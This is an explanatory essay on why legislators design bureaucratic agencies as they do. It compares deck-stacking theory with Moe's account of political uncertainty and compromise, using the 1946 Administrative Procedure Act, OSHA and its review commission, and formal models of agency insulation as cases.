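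Opponents of the clean-air rules tried to use a study to delay them. The 1976 bills set up a National Commission on Air Quality. Senator Frank Moss of Utah, a state with many national parks, proposed that Congress wait for the commission's report before writing the rules into law. The Senate rejected this 63 to 31, and the House rejected a similar proposal 199 to 156. Both chambers then voted to have the study and the rules at the same time.

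The 1970 law made carmakers guarantee their pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles. Independent mechanics feared that carmakers would require owners to have repairs done at the carmakers' dealers. The House proposed cutting the guarantee to eighteen months or 18,000 miles and requiring the EPA to get the Federal Trade Commission's agreement before lengthening it. The commission had already warned that the longer guarantee could harm competition, so the House could expect it to refuse. Congress settled on two years or 24,000 miles and dropped the requirement for the commission's agreement.

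These episodes show that legislators and their opponents both saw procedures as a way to win arguments about policy. By McCubbins and colleagues' own account, most of the attempts failed because opponents understood their purpose. The case therefore gives little evidence about whether a stacked deck, once Congress has enacted it, changes what an agency does. It also shows a difficulty with using courts to control an agency, because the lawsuit that was supposed to hold the EPA to the law moved policy away from what McCubbins and colleagues believe Congress had agreed. They acknowledge that courts can cause drift too, and that politicians will find the Supreme Court harder to restrain than an agency. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz object more generally that judges have policy preferences of their own and can pursue them through how they interpret procedures.

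### Medicare's doctors

For a long time, few scholars checked whether agencies favour the groups that Congress wanted to help. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, did so for Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. In 1989 Congress ordered a new Medicare fee schedule for doctors. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Physician Payment Reform Under Medicare*, expected the schedule to raise rates for visits relative to technical procedures, which would favour medical specialties over surgery. A lot of money was at stake, as Medicare paid physicians an estimated $30.7 billion outside managed care in the 1997 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare*.

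The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, had to work out the details. It published a draft on 5 July 1991, took comments and issued the final rule on 25 November. If this comment process stacked the deck, the agency should have responded most to the doctors whom Congress had meant to help. Balla found that it instead responded more to doctors who expected lower fees. He concluded that some procedures "do not operate as instruments of political control", though he added that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

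The theory's defenders could answer that he looked for deck-stacking in the wrong place. The Administrative Procedure Act requires almost every agency to take comments, so Congress did not design this process to help family doctors over surgeons. It had already favoured the family doctors when it decided how to set the fees. The comment period may also have worked as an early warning. A Senate Finance subcommittee held a hearing on the draft on 19 July, two weeks after it came out and four months before the final rule. The head of the agency testified, and so did a representative of the American College of Physicians, which speaks for specialists in internal medicine. McCubbins and colleagues expect delay to create this kind of opportunity, although the hearing alone doesn't prove that senators changed the result.

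A defender could also appeal to mirroring: surgeons had a great deal to lose from the reform, so perhaps Congress wanted them to have a say in how the agency carried it out. But if help for the winners confirms deck-stacking and help for the losers confirms mirroring, almost any result will fit the theory. John Huber and Charles Shipan complained in 2002 that the theory was too general to test easily or refute. Making it testable would require saying in advance which groups a particular procedure should help, as Balla did.

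De Figueiredo and Stiglitz reviewed the research and found little direct evidence for or against the claim that procedures keep agencies faithful to what legislators intended. They also pointed out that fire alarms can be unreliable, because the groups that are supposed to report on an agency have their own aims and may exaggerate or mislead when they complain to Congress.

Research on the comment process gives some reason to expect results like Balla's. In a 2005 study of a Treasury rule on financial privacy, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that individual members of the public sent most of the comments, but few of them understood the difference between the regulation and the statute behind it. The comments that matter tend to come from a few groups with a strong interest in the rule. In Balla's case, doctors who stood to lose money had a strong reason to organise. Much of the bargaining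 also happens in private, often before the agency has published a draft. A procedure that is open to everyone may therefore mostly help people who are already well organised, whether or not legislators wanted to help them.

Congress nevertheless seems to have influence over agencies. In a study published in 2014, Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin asked agency officials how much influence various groups had over their policies. On a scale from −4, where congressional committees dominate completely, to 4, where the White House does, the average answer appears to lie between 0 and 1, according to de Figueiredo and Stiglitz. The committees have a lot of influence by this measure, even though they can't dismiss anyone. Procedures may be part of the reason, but committees also hold hearings and set budgets, and the survey can't separate these effects.

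## Where do the two theories disagree?

Moe and the deck-stacking theorists can explain the same clause in a statute differently, as with slow procedures. In the 1970s a Senate committee polled about a thousand lawyers who practised before eight major commissions, and the problem they named most often was undue delay. McCubbins and colleagues cite this poll among several reports and point out that Congress and presidents have persistently ignored advice to speed things up. On their theory, delay gives politicians time to stop an agency that strays. Moe would say that delay protects a policy from the next government, or that the agency's enemies asked for it. Both theories can explain slow procedures, so a fair test needs a case where their predictions differ.

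### What would tell them apart

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that the politicians who design an agency fear the agency and each other, while Moe argues that they mostly fear whoever wins the next election. One could test the two theories by following the same coalition over time. If it adds safeguards as its election prospects worsen, while the agency and its staff stay the same, Moe's theory is the better explanation. If a coalition that is sure of staying in office adds just as many safeguards, it is probably worried about the agency.

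The theories also disagree about who designs agencies. McCubbins and colleagues think legislators and the president do, while Moe thinks these politicians mostly supply what interest groups demand. In a 1987 article, which Wikisum summarises, Moe accused scholars of exaggerating how much Congress controls agencies. Weingast and others had used the Federal Trade Commission as their example. Moe replied that President Nixon had changed the commission by appointing two successive chairmen who cleared out patronage employees, and that many members of Congress resisted because they valued those jobs. The best evidence would come from a clause that the winning group wants but that requires legislators to give up something they value. Legislators should refuse such a clause if they design agencies for themselves and accept it if they take orders from groups.

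Knowing who asked for a duty to report to Congress can help show what procedures are for. Legislators who want to keep control should welcome the duty, because they can use the reports to detect drift. Moe's winning group should oppose it, because a hostile committee could use the same reports later. Selin finds that agencies with the marks of independence tend to have inspectors general, which fits the first view, although a later Congress may have added the inspectors general.

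In both theories, opponents have a place in the agency's procedures. Under mirroring, they use it to defend their share of the bargain, while in Moe's theory they use it to make the agency fail. The actions a rule slows down are a clue to its purpose. A rule that makes the original policy hard to abandon but easy to carry out protects a bargain. If a rule also slows the agency when it is doing what the law orders, an opponent probably wanted it.

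A coalition may have no bargain to protect. *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* (Jorgensen and Shepsle 1994) describes a hypothetical coalition in which one faction insists on protecting the nation's air without exception and the other insists on allowing some pollution in unspoiled areas. If neither can give way, they may write both instructions into the law and let the courts choose. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare this to choosing an even chance of $100 over a certain $50. Their example closely resembles the clean-air dispute of the 1970s. If Congress had deliberately left that question open, the court could not have caused drift by answering it.

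Finally, Moe and the deck-stacking theorists disagree about how well the agency will work. McCubbins and colleagues say that, other things being equal, legislators prefer an efficient agency because it delivers more to their constituents. A stacked agency would be biased, but it should serve its favoured groups well. Moe expects even those groups to get a clumsy agency. If the people a law was meant to help complain from the beginning that the agency can't do its job, that is evidence for Moe's theory. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which issued so few standards, seems to fit his theory better.

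### One kind of drift for another

In their 1989 reply to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, Horn and Shepsle identified the trade-off between the two kinds of drift, which arises because a structure that keeps an agency responsive to current politicians will also keep it responsive to future ones.

The length of a director's term shows how this works. Suppose the River Board has a single director, a chemist who would set the fertiliser limit at 6. The cities' bargain was 10, and the farm party wants 20. The cities have just taken office and face an election in four years. If the director serves one-year terms and wants to be reappointed, the limit will be 10 under the cities and 20 under the farm party. If the director serves a nonrenewable eight-year term, the limit will be 6 throughout.

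The harm to the cities can be measured as the limit's distance from 10, added up over eight years. The long term does 4 units of harm a year, for a total of 32. The short term does none in the first four years, then a total of 40 if the farm party wins. The cities should therefore choose the long term only if they think their chance of losing is above 80%. But if they can find a chemist who would set the limit at 8, the long term does only 16 units of harm, and they should choose it if they think their chance of losing is above 40%. The right length depends on the election, as Moe would expect, and on how far the director will stray, as McCubbins and colleagues would expect.

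Procedures offer a partial way out, because courts and outside groups can enforce them whoever is in office. The three authors of the deck-stacking theory made this explicit ten years later under their joint pen name. McNollgast (1999), in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, write the agency's cost of making a rule, in slightly simplified notation, as

C(R) = K(P) + f(|R − R₀|, P)

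R is the rule the agency makes, R₀ is the policy in the original bargain, and P is how demanding the procedures are. K is the burden of making any rule, even a faithful one. The second part, f, is the extra burden of departing from the bargain, and it grows with the distance between R and R₀. The agency weighs these burdens against what it wants. The formula is the same whether the agency's staff or a newly elected president chose the goal, so the same procedures can limit both kinds of drift.

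Suppose each milligram the limit moves away from 10 takes the River Board 4 units of legal work. A one-milligram step towards the director's preferred limit is worth less the closer the limit already is, falling from 10 units with 10 milligrams to go to 4 units with 4 to go. The chemist who wants 6 starts 4 milligrams away, so he or she gains nothing by moving and leaves the limit at 10. A farm-party director who wants 20 raises the limit but stops at 16, because the next milligram is worth only the 4 units of work it takes.

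Even so, the board incurs K for every rule, including one that keeps the limit at 10. Someone who wanted the board to fail would try to make K as large as possible. Procedures also help the cities choose a director's term, because a director who will keep the limit at 10 can safely serve longer.

Shepsle later warned against relying too much on insulation. In a lecture published as *The political economy of state reform* (1999), he criticised World Bank economists for wanting to keep economic policy away from politicians. He argued that elections make politicians short-sighted but also responsive to voters, and that a government loses legitimacy if it gives up that responsiveness. He preferred to make short-sighted leaders depend on people who expect to be around for longer. In his parable, an old farmer wants to eat the goose that lays golden eggs but can't kill it without the help of his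 eldest son, who stands to inherit it.

### The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946

McNollgast's 1999 article on the Administrative Procedure Act brings the deck-stacking theory much closer to Moe's. It adds coalitional drift, which it calls "political drift", and credits Moe with showing that the groups behind a law demand protection against this drift.

The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of regulation and relief, started in 1933. While Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, they created agencies with few procedural duties and often restricted the courts' power to review them. They had reason to distrust judges, who issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws within two years of Roosevelt's inauguration.

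Opponents of the New Deal wanted stricter procedures, and in 1940 they got the Walter–Logan bill through Congress with support from the American Bar Association. The bill would have given a federal appeals court sweeping power to review agency rules. Anyone with a substantial interest in a rule less than three years old could also have demanded a public hearing to reconsider it. The bill exempted nearly all the agencies that existed before 1933, which suggests that its sponsors were more worried about the New Deal than about procedure in general.

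Roosevelt vetoed it, complaining of lawyers who wanted "all processes of government conducted through lawsuits". The House voted 153 to 127 to override him, short of the two-thirds needed. Republicans supported the override by 114 to 2, and northern Democrats opposed it by 93 to 12.

By 1946 Roosevelt was dead, and few people expected his successor, Harry Truman, to keep the presidency. Democrats thought they might lose Congress that year, as they did, and the White House in 1948. A Republican president could then have undone much of the New Deal by appointing hostile agency heads, even if Democrats still held one chamber and could block repeal. Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices and 184 lower-court judges, so judicial review now looked like a way to protect his programmes.

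McNollgast argue that these changes led New Deal Democrats to accept the restrictions they had fought. The 1946 act required agencies to publish how they worked and to let people comment on proposed rules. Groups that benefited from the New Deal would therefore hear of an attack in time to ask Congress for help. The act also let courts decide what a statute meant, so a new agency head could not simply announce a different interpretation.

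The Republicans' support is harder to explain, since the act would constrain a president they hoped to elect. McNollgast answer that Republicans weren't sure of winning, and that the act would slow down the New Deal agencies in the meantime. If they did win both the presidency and Congress, they could still repeal the New Deal laws. Truman won in 1948, and by McNollgast's reckoning the country didn't elect a president hostile to the New Deal until 1980.

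The timing fits political uncertainty well, but the statistical evidence is less direct. The House and Senate took no recorded vote on the 1946 act, so McNollgast analysed the votes on Walter–Logan instead. Members' views on economic regulation strongly predicted how they voted, even among Democrats alone. McNollgast's measure of members' support for political and civil rights had no statistically significant effect, although the model had given it a role. This is good evidence that legislators saw procedures as a way to fight over policy, but it can't show why the Democrats changed their minds six years later. Their election prospects worsened in the same years as the courts became friendlier, and either change might have been enough.

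George Shepherd, a legal scholar who had worked as a research assistant on McNollgast's project, gave a rival account in his 1996 article *Fierce Compromise*. He described the act as a compromise that ended a decade of fighting and that neither side loved. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) summarises the compromise as a balance between bureaucratic expertise and accountability to the legislature. Republicans told Congress they would have preferred stricter controls, but they offered no amendments because the administration would accept nothing tougher and they feared upsetting the agreement.

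McNollgast also call the act a compromise, so the disagreement is about what the Democrats wanted from it. Democrats who only wanted to end the conflict would have given up as little as possible, while Democrats who wanted to restrain a future Republican president would have asked for some restrictions themselves.

The act's contents partly support both theories. The political scientist Martin Shapiro, in a 1988 book that McNollgast quote, wrote that conservatives got most of what they wanted for decisions about particular people and companies, including courtlike procedures and fairly strict review. New Dealers won almost completely on general rules. Agencies did not have to hold trial-like hearings or compile a record for the courts, and judges could overturn a rule only if it was arbitrary or irrational. People who expected to lose control of the agencies would have had good reason to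 make rules harder to change, so the provisions on general rules look more like a settlement. But the act required more openness than Walter–Logan and covered nearly all agencies outside defence, which suggests that Democrats wanted to be able to monitor a Republican administration.

Some scholars give party conflict a smaller role. In *The Origins of the APA*, Rabkin questions Shepherd's view, which he says has become conventional wisdom. Lawyers had done serious work on the problem. According to *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), a committee Roosevelt requested produced 27 studies of how agencies operated, which informed its proposals to Congress. Kovacs, in *Avoiding Authoritarianism in the Administrative Procedure Act*, emphasises a fear that the United States would follow other countries into dictatorship.

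These concerns help explain why a law on procedure attracted such wide support. They explain its timing less well, because Americans already had reason to fear dictatorship in 1940, when northern Democrats voted to uphold Roosevelt's veto. Fear of losing the presidency probably helped persuade those Democrats to negotiate in 1946, but the light requirements they secured for rulemaking suggest that they also hoped to keep running the agencies.

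## Why are some agencies built to be weak?

New Dealers and conservatives each got part of what they wanted from the Administrative Procedure Act. Terry Moe thinks most new agencies begin with a deal of this kind, and that the deal usually makes them worse at their work. He calls this political compromise, the second force in his theory after political uncertainty. A group that wants an agency rarely has the votes to pass a bill alone, so it needs the consent of people who would prefer no agency at all. In a passage that Wikisum quotes, Moe says these opponents are "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy". The result is a compromise structure, an agency design with weaknesses that opponents demanded in return for letting the agency exist.

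Opponents who can block a bill have reason to compromise only if they might later lose that power. Suppose the farm party can block the River Board this year, but the cities will create a strong board without the farm party's consent if they win the next election. A strong board would benefit the cities by 20 and harm the farms by 20. The farm party offers to vote now for a board that must hold a trial-like hearing before it sets any limit. That board would benefit the cities by 12 and harm the farms by 8.

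The farm party gains from this deal if it thinks the cities have more than a 40% chance of winning, since 40% of 20 is 8. The cities gain if they think their chance is below 60%. If both sides put the cities' chance between 40% and 60%, both would vote for the weaker board. The deal is possible because the hearings help the farms more than they hurt the cities.

Supporters insulate an agency to protect its work, but opponents want it to do less from the start. Moe expects opponents to seek more political control instead of insulation, for example through appointment rules that let politicians direct the agency. He also expects them to demand "objective" assessments of each decision's effects, which take time to prepare and give critics something to attack. An agency can therefore end up constrained by detailed duties that its supporters wrote and exposed to political controls that its opponents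 wanted.

Court review can serve either side. Environmental groups sued to make the EPA act, but a company can sue to delay a rule. Whom review helps depends on who may bring a case, what they may complain about, and what happens while the case is pending. A company may gain a lot even from a case it expects to lose if the appeal suspends its duties, but it gains little from a slow court if it must obey while it appeals.

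### The Occupational Safety and Health Act

Moe's example of compromise is the workplace safety law that President Nixon signed on 29 December 1970. In *Administrative Separation of Functions*, Mintz (1998), who was a senior Labor Department lawyer for workplace safety until 1982, traces how Congress argued over the law for two years. Both sides came to accept that the government would issue safety standards, inspect workplaces and penalise employers who broke the rules, and that employers could appeal. They disagreed about which office should do each job.

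The unions wanted a single agency in the Labor Department, where they had influence, to write safety standards, enforce them and hear appeals. The Cato Institute's *Politics Polarity Limits OSHA Reform* gives that influence as the reason OSHA was placed there. Business groups would accept inspectors and prosecutors in the Labor Department, but they wanted a three-member board outside it to write the standards and a separate commission to hear appeals. Senator Dominick of Colorado, who spoke for the business position, warned that "concentration of power gives rise to a great potential for abuse".

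The Nixon administration had also wanted to keep the Labor Department from setting standards. Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, introduced the administration's bill in 1969. It would have had one national board write the standards and judge the cases, leaving the department only to inspect and prosecute. The House later passed a bill closer to what business wanted, with two separate bodies whose members the president would appoint.

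The unions fought hard against the standards board. They argued that neither the Constitution nor the Administrative Procedure Act required it, and that separating rule-writing from enforcement would cripple policy and leave nobody accountable. The Senate labor committee agreed and rejected both bodies that business had asked for, because it wanted the people who wrote the rules to be responsible for making them work.

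Javits then proposed the compromise that became law. The Labor Department kept both standards and inspections, in a new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Appeals went to a three-member Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Javits said the commission would greatly speed up enforcement and would fit traditional ideas of due process better. He also thought the Secretary of Labor would otherwise have too many cases to review personally and would hand them to a panel that wasn't independent.

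Research went to a third body, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in what is now the Department of Health and Human Services. NIOSH studies hazards and recommends standards, which OSHA is free to ignore. Its placement had an innocent reason, since the health department already employed government specialists in workplace disease. But Moe called the overall arrangement "ingeniously fragmented" and held that business had imposed it through compromise.

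The rules on appeals favour employers. An employer has fifteen working days to contest a citation, OSHA's formal notice of a violation, or its penalty. Workers' representatives can contest only the deadline for fixing the hazard, although they may take part in a case once it starts. ACUS's *The Split Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986) explains that an employer who doesn't contest within the fifteen days loses the right to any review. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reports that companies that contest don't have to pay the fines or make the safety changes while their cases wait.

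### The case for a separate judge

Supporters of the commission thought the office that accuses someone shouldn't also decide the case, a reason unrelated to weakening OSHA. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call split enforcement, one agency writes and enforces the rules and another judges disputes about them.

In 1941 the committee whose studies helped shape the Administrative Procedure Act wrote that someone who has "buried himself in one side of an issue" can't judge it dispassionately. Mintz recounts that the committee still rejected having separate agencies prosecute and judge cases, because it expected them to quarrel and to split responsibility for policy. It thought that separating people inside one agency would be enough. Under the 1946 act, an independent judge holds the hearing, and staff who investigated or prosecuted a case can't help to decide it. But the act exempts agency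 heads, so a member of the Federal Trade Commission can take part in investigating and prosecuting a company and later vote on the verdict.

Congress therefore had a problem to solve in 1970, though the Constitution didn't require a solution. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that one body may investigate and judge the same person unless the risk of unfairness is intolerably high. Congress had already gone beyond this minimum in 1947, when it split the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. It gave the power to prosecute to a general counsel, whom the president appoints separately, and left the board to judge cases.

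Fairness explains the commission better than it explains the separate standards board that business also wanted. The board would have done little for an employer facing a fine, because writing a standard doesn't decide whether anyone has broken it. But it would have taken the most important decisions away from the department where unions had influence. Business got the commission, for which it had the better argument, but not the board, as one would expect if the deciding votes belonged to senators who cared about due process and did not want to cripple the agency.

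The later history of mine safety also counts against a purely hostile reading. In 1977 Congress moved mine safety from the Interior Department to the Labor Department and gave it a review commission closely modelled on the one from 1970. Congress wanted to keep the mine programme clear of the controversies around OSHA, so it could have chosen another structure if the split between enforcer and judge had looked like sabotage, though mine operators may have insisted on the split. Unlike the 1970 act, the 1977 law generally requires mine operators to fix a hazard even while they contest the citation. The risk to workers during an appeal under the 1970 act therefore comes from letting employers postpone repairs, not from having a separate judge.

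### Whose reading of a rule counts?

As the 1941 committee had expected, OSHA and the commission soon quarreled. They disagreed about what kind of body the commission was, and Mintz describes three disputes that ended up in the federal courts.

One was about whether the commission could appear in an appeals court to defend its own decisions. Some courts said it could, because Javits had compared it to the Federal Trade Commission, which defends its own decisions in court. Others noticed that his 1969 bill had given the board a lawyer for such cases and that his later amendment hadn't. A federal appeals court concluded in 1980 that the commission was purely a judge, with "no direct policy role", and had no more reason to defend its rulings than a trial court has. Most appeals courts came to agree.

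The commission also claimed the power to review the Labor Department's decisions to withdraw or settle a citation. This would have let it continue a case after the prosecutor had dropped it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1985, in a case about a withdrawn citation.

The most important dispute for policy was over who interprets ambiguous standards. Judges at the time usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of its own rule, but here two agencies could read the same rule differently. In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Labor Department had cited a steel company over the respirators given to its coke-oven workers, but the commission read the rule more narrowly and threw out the citation. The Supreme Court held that judges should follow the department, which writes the standards, as long as its reading was reasonable.

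OSHA thus won all three disputes, leaving the commission weaker than it would have been with the power to make policy. If business had hoped the commission could soften the standards by interpreting them, the courts removed most of that possibility. But employers and inspectors had to wait two decades to learn whose interpretation counted. OSHA's victory may also be worth less since 2019, when the Supreme Court told judges to try hard to work out a rule's meaning themselves before deferring to any agency.

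### Twenty-four standards in seventeen years

OSHA has written few new standards. Shapiro and McGarity, in *Reorienting OSHA*, counted 24 health rules for particular substances in the agency's first seventeen years. A professional body of industrial hygienists had recommended exposure limits for about 300 chemicals that OSHA either did not limit or limited less strictly. OSHA had no standard, or an inadequate one, for more than half of 110 workplace chemicals that the National Cancer Institute considered known or suspected causes of cancer.

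Shapiro and McGarity partly blame the separation of research from standard-setting. Many of the government's experts on workplace health worked for NIOSH, which was in a different department from OSHA and had other priorities. NIOSH had recommended new or stricter limits for more than 100 chemicals, but a former director of health standards at OSHA told Shapiro and McGarity that NIOSH didn't supply enough information for OSHA to regulate. In 1977, congressional auditors had found that the two agencies rarely worked together and didn't collect data jointly, and that this delayed standards.

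Other causes had little to do with the deal of 1970. No health and safety agency had managed to regulate more than three controversial chemicals in a year, so even an undivided agency would have left most of the 300 unregulated. OSHA also gets less help from industry than the Food and Drug Administration, because drug companies need approval before they can sell and so have good reason to provide data quickly. An employer facing an expensive new limit saves money for as long as OSHA lacks the evidence to impose it. Poor management made things worse. OSHA had seven heads between 1971 and 1988, and the post was empty for about 29 months in total.

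The courts then made each standard harder to write. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, because the agency hadn't first shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 with a single rule that set limits for 428 substances. Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was too thin, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, sued because it thought some limits were too weak. In 1992 an appeals court threw out the whole rule because OSHA hadn't justified the limits substance by substance, which left workers with the old limits.

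In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in OSHA's favor, holding that the agency must not set its limits by weighing costs against benefits, because Congress had put workers' health above everything except whether a standard was achievable. Shapiro and McGarity read the decision as freeing OSHA from the main demand in President Reagan's order of that year, that a regulation's benefits exceed its costs. But OSHA still had to study the costs and benefits of its major rules, and the White House still reviewed those rules.

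This exposure to the White House came from the unions' choice to ask for an agency in the Labor Department, under a secretary whom any president could replace. *Liberalism at Work*, a history of OSHA, argues that Congress left workers "vulnerable to the short-run balance of political forces", because their protection depended on an agency setting and enforcing standards. The independent board that business proposed might have escaped White House review, as other independent commissions did until 2025. The two sides therefore don't match Moe's list very well, since the agency's supporters wanted it close to a political department while its opponents wanted part of its work somewhere more independent. The unions may have trusted the department's staff more than they feared its future secretaries, or they may have misjudged the risk.

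### The separate bodies in 2026

The commission can't decide a case without two of its three members. *Review Commission Gains Quorum After Senate Confirmations* (Neuroth, 2020) describes it as "a panel of one" from April 2019 until the Senate filled two seats the following January. In March 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025) reported that the commission had gone nearly two years without a quorum. The last member's term ended that April, leaving the commission with no members for several months.

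The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare, a former Labor Department lawyer, in October 2025, and he took office as the commission's chairman on 24 November (OSHRC, 2025). But a single member can't issue decisions (The National Law Review, *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC*, 2025). President Trump nominated Michael Doyle to a second seat in August 2026. According to the Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations* list, his name reached the Senate's calendar on 18 November, but the Senate had not confirmed him by the start of December. The commission therefore appears to have gone about three and a half years without enough members to act.

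OSHRC's docket has hardly moved, although Javits had expected a separate commission to speed up enforcement. Its *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026) shows 36 cases pending at both the start and end of the month, with none added or decided. The oldest case in its *Commissioners' Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026) had been pending since October 2021.

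Many disputes can still end during the freeze, because an administrative law judge hears each one first and the ruling becomes final unless the commission takes the case up. But the 36 stuck cases include questions that employers and inspectors need answered, and only the commission or a court can answer them with authority. An employer who did nothing wrong also has to wait to clear its name. OSHA probably loses more by waiting than the employer does, since the employer doesn't have to pay or make repairs in the meantime.

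Nobody in 1970 planned for empty seats, but the commission's design allows them to stay empty, and presidents and senators of both parties have let that happen. When a department's secretary leaves, an acting secretary can take over the same day, but the general law on temporary appointments doesn't cover members of commissions like this one. An administration that wants less enforcement can therefore get some by leaving seats unfilled.

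An administration can also weaken an agency more directly. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired a member of the mine safety commission and closed its Pittsburgh office. Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that the commission would also lose its quorum in August, when two other members' terms ran out. Lawyers expected the vacancies to last, partly because the law requires members to be experts in mine safety. That requirement looks like a safeguard for good decisions, but it also makes the seats harder to fill.

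In April 2025 the health department moved to lay off most of NIOSH's staff, but it later withdrew many of the notices. NIOSH belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had about 30% fewer working employees in May 2026 than in March 2025, according to a union-backed estimate in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* (2026). NIOSH's own losses may be larger or smaller. The Secretary of Labor needs NIOSH's research to write standards but has no authority over the health department, which decides how many people do that research.

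## Which parties gain most from insulation?

De Figueiredo built a formal model from Moe's assumptions to test whether Moe's conclusions follow from them, and his criticism of Moe's choice of cases comes from that model. In it, two interest groups compete repeatedly for power, and the winner can protect its own programme or destroy the other's. Moe's theory is also about interest groups, but the reasoning works equally well for parties, and de Figueiredo applies it to parties in most of his evidence.

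He starts with a "reciprocity game" in which no group can insulate its agencies, and asks when rivals would leave each other's agencies alone. A group that can trust its opponents to do this has little reason to burden its own agency with protection.

### When rivals show restraint

Suppose the cities have their River Board and the farm party has an Irrigation Office, whose canals undo some of the board's work. The cities win each election with probability γ, and the farm party wins with probability 1 − γ. A party gets 1 for each term in which only its own programme stands, and 0 when only its rival's does. If both programmes stand, each party gets β, a number between 0 and 1. Each party multiplies the value of a future benefit by δ for every term until it arrives. With δ = 0.9, a benefit one term away counts for 90% as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit two terms away counts for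 81% as much.

The cities have just won and must decide whether to close the Irrigation Office. If they close it, they get 1 this term, but from then on the farm party will close the River Board whenever it governs, and the cities will keep doing the same to the Irrigation Office. The cities can then expect an average of γ in each later term. With δ = 0.9, all the later terms together count nine times as much as the present one, so closing the office is worth 1 + 9γ. If the cities leave the office open and the farm party leaves the River Board open in return, the cities get β in every term, which is worth 10β.

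For any δ, the cities do at least as well from restraint if

β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − γ)

and the farm party does if

β ≥ 1 − δγ.

Both parties must agree to a truce, so β has to reach the larger of these two numbers. At even odds, with δ = 0.9, both are 0.55. If the cities win 80% of elections, the farm party would accept a truce with β at only 0.28, but the cities would require 0.82 because the farm party could retaliate in only one term in five.

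Close competition therefore makes restraint easier, which a reader of Moe would not expect. If the next election is a toss-up, today's winner has a lot to lose from starting a feud. De Figueiredo presents this as an effect of political uncertainty, by which he means a close contest, but a footnote in his paper suggests that uncertainty itself isn't the cause. If the two parties took turns in office on a fixed schedule, with no uncertainty, a β of 0.53 would be enough to sustain restraint. Retaliation would be certain to come next term, whereas under random elections a party that breaks the truce might get lucky and keep winning. Parties show restraint because they expect to be out of power soon and often.

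The truce must also increase the total benefit to the two parties. If two standing programmes split the same benefit (β = 0.5), restraint fails whatever the odds. Restraint can hold only if both parties dislike sharp reversals, programmes work better when they aren't repeatedly dismantled, or the parties care about different things and can each give way on what matters less to them.

A direct fight over one number can also leave room for a truce. Suppose the cities want the fertiliser limit at 10 milligrams per litre, the farm party wants 20, and each party's loss grows with the square of the limit's distance from its preferred level. One big loss then hurts more than several small ones, so both sides would rather avoid swings. At even odds and δ = 0.9, the cities would accept any limit below about 16.7 instead of starting a feud, and the farm party would accept any limit above about 13.3,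 so any limit between the two can last. If the cities win 80% of elections, the range narrows to between 11.5 and 14.2, which is much closer to what the cities want.

This argument assumes that one violation ends cooperation for good, a punishment game theorists call a "grim trigger". Real parties do reconcile, but de Figueiredo shows in an appendix that feuds of limited length produce the same pattern. These shorter feuds deter less, so the truce has to be worth more to the parties for it to hold.

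### What veto points change

Where new laws are easy to pass, agencies are protected only if the parties restrain themselves. A parliamentary majority that writes elaborate safeguards into a statute can expect the next majority to repeal them easily, so de Figueiredo treats the reciprocity game as a rough model of parliamentary government. In the United States, veto points let a group protect its agency without relying on its opponents' goodwill.

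Veto points also make goodwill harder to get. Suppose a party can change policy only when it holds the House, the Senate and the presidency, and each is an independent coin toss. Each party then holds all three in only one term in eight, so a party that closes its rival's programme can expect a long wait before the rival can respond. With δ = 0.9, the model's equations imply that the β needed for a truce rises from 0.55 to about 0.65. American parties should therefore be less restrained than parliamentary ones in equally close contests, and they can also insulate their programmes instead of relying on a truce.

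### When insulation pays

The "insulation game" adds the option of insulating a programme, which a party may do the first time it wins. An insulated programme survives permanently, whoever governs, but delivers only a share α of its normal value. If α is 0.75, the detailed rules, lawsuits and slow procedures remove a quarter of the value the party would get from a flexible agency.

Take a rival who overturns programmes when it can and doesn't insulate its own. If the cities keep a flexible River Board, they get 1 now and an average of γ in later terms, as in the feud. If they insulate the board, they get α in every term they govern, because they can still close the Irrigation Office. In the terms when the farm party governs, both programmes stand and the cities get αβ instead of nothing. Comparing the two totals gives the smallest α at which insulation pays:

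α ≥ s / (s + δ(1 − γ)β), where s = 1 − δ(1 − γ).

Apart from a common scaling factor, s in the formula is the value of the flexible agency, and δ(1 − γ)β is the value that an indestructible agency would add during terms in opposition. The table shows the results for δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, a value at which no truce can hold. The unit is one term of undisturbed control.

| Chance of governing | Value of flexible agency | Value of insulated agency that keeps 75% | Smallest share worth accepting |
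|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 0.90 |

A party that governs one term in five would give up more than half of its agency's value to protect the rest, while the party that usually wins would give up a tenth at most. Insulation reduces what a party gets from the agency while in office but protects the agency's remaining value while the party is in opposition. A party that seldom governs therefore loses little and benefits from the protection most of the time. A party with almost no chance of governing again would accept an agency that kept only 18% of its value.

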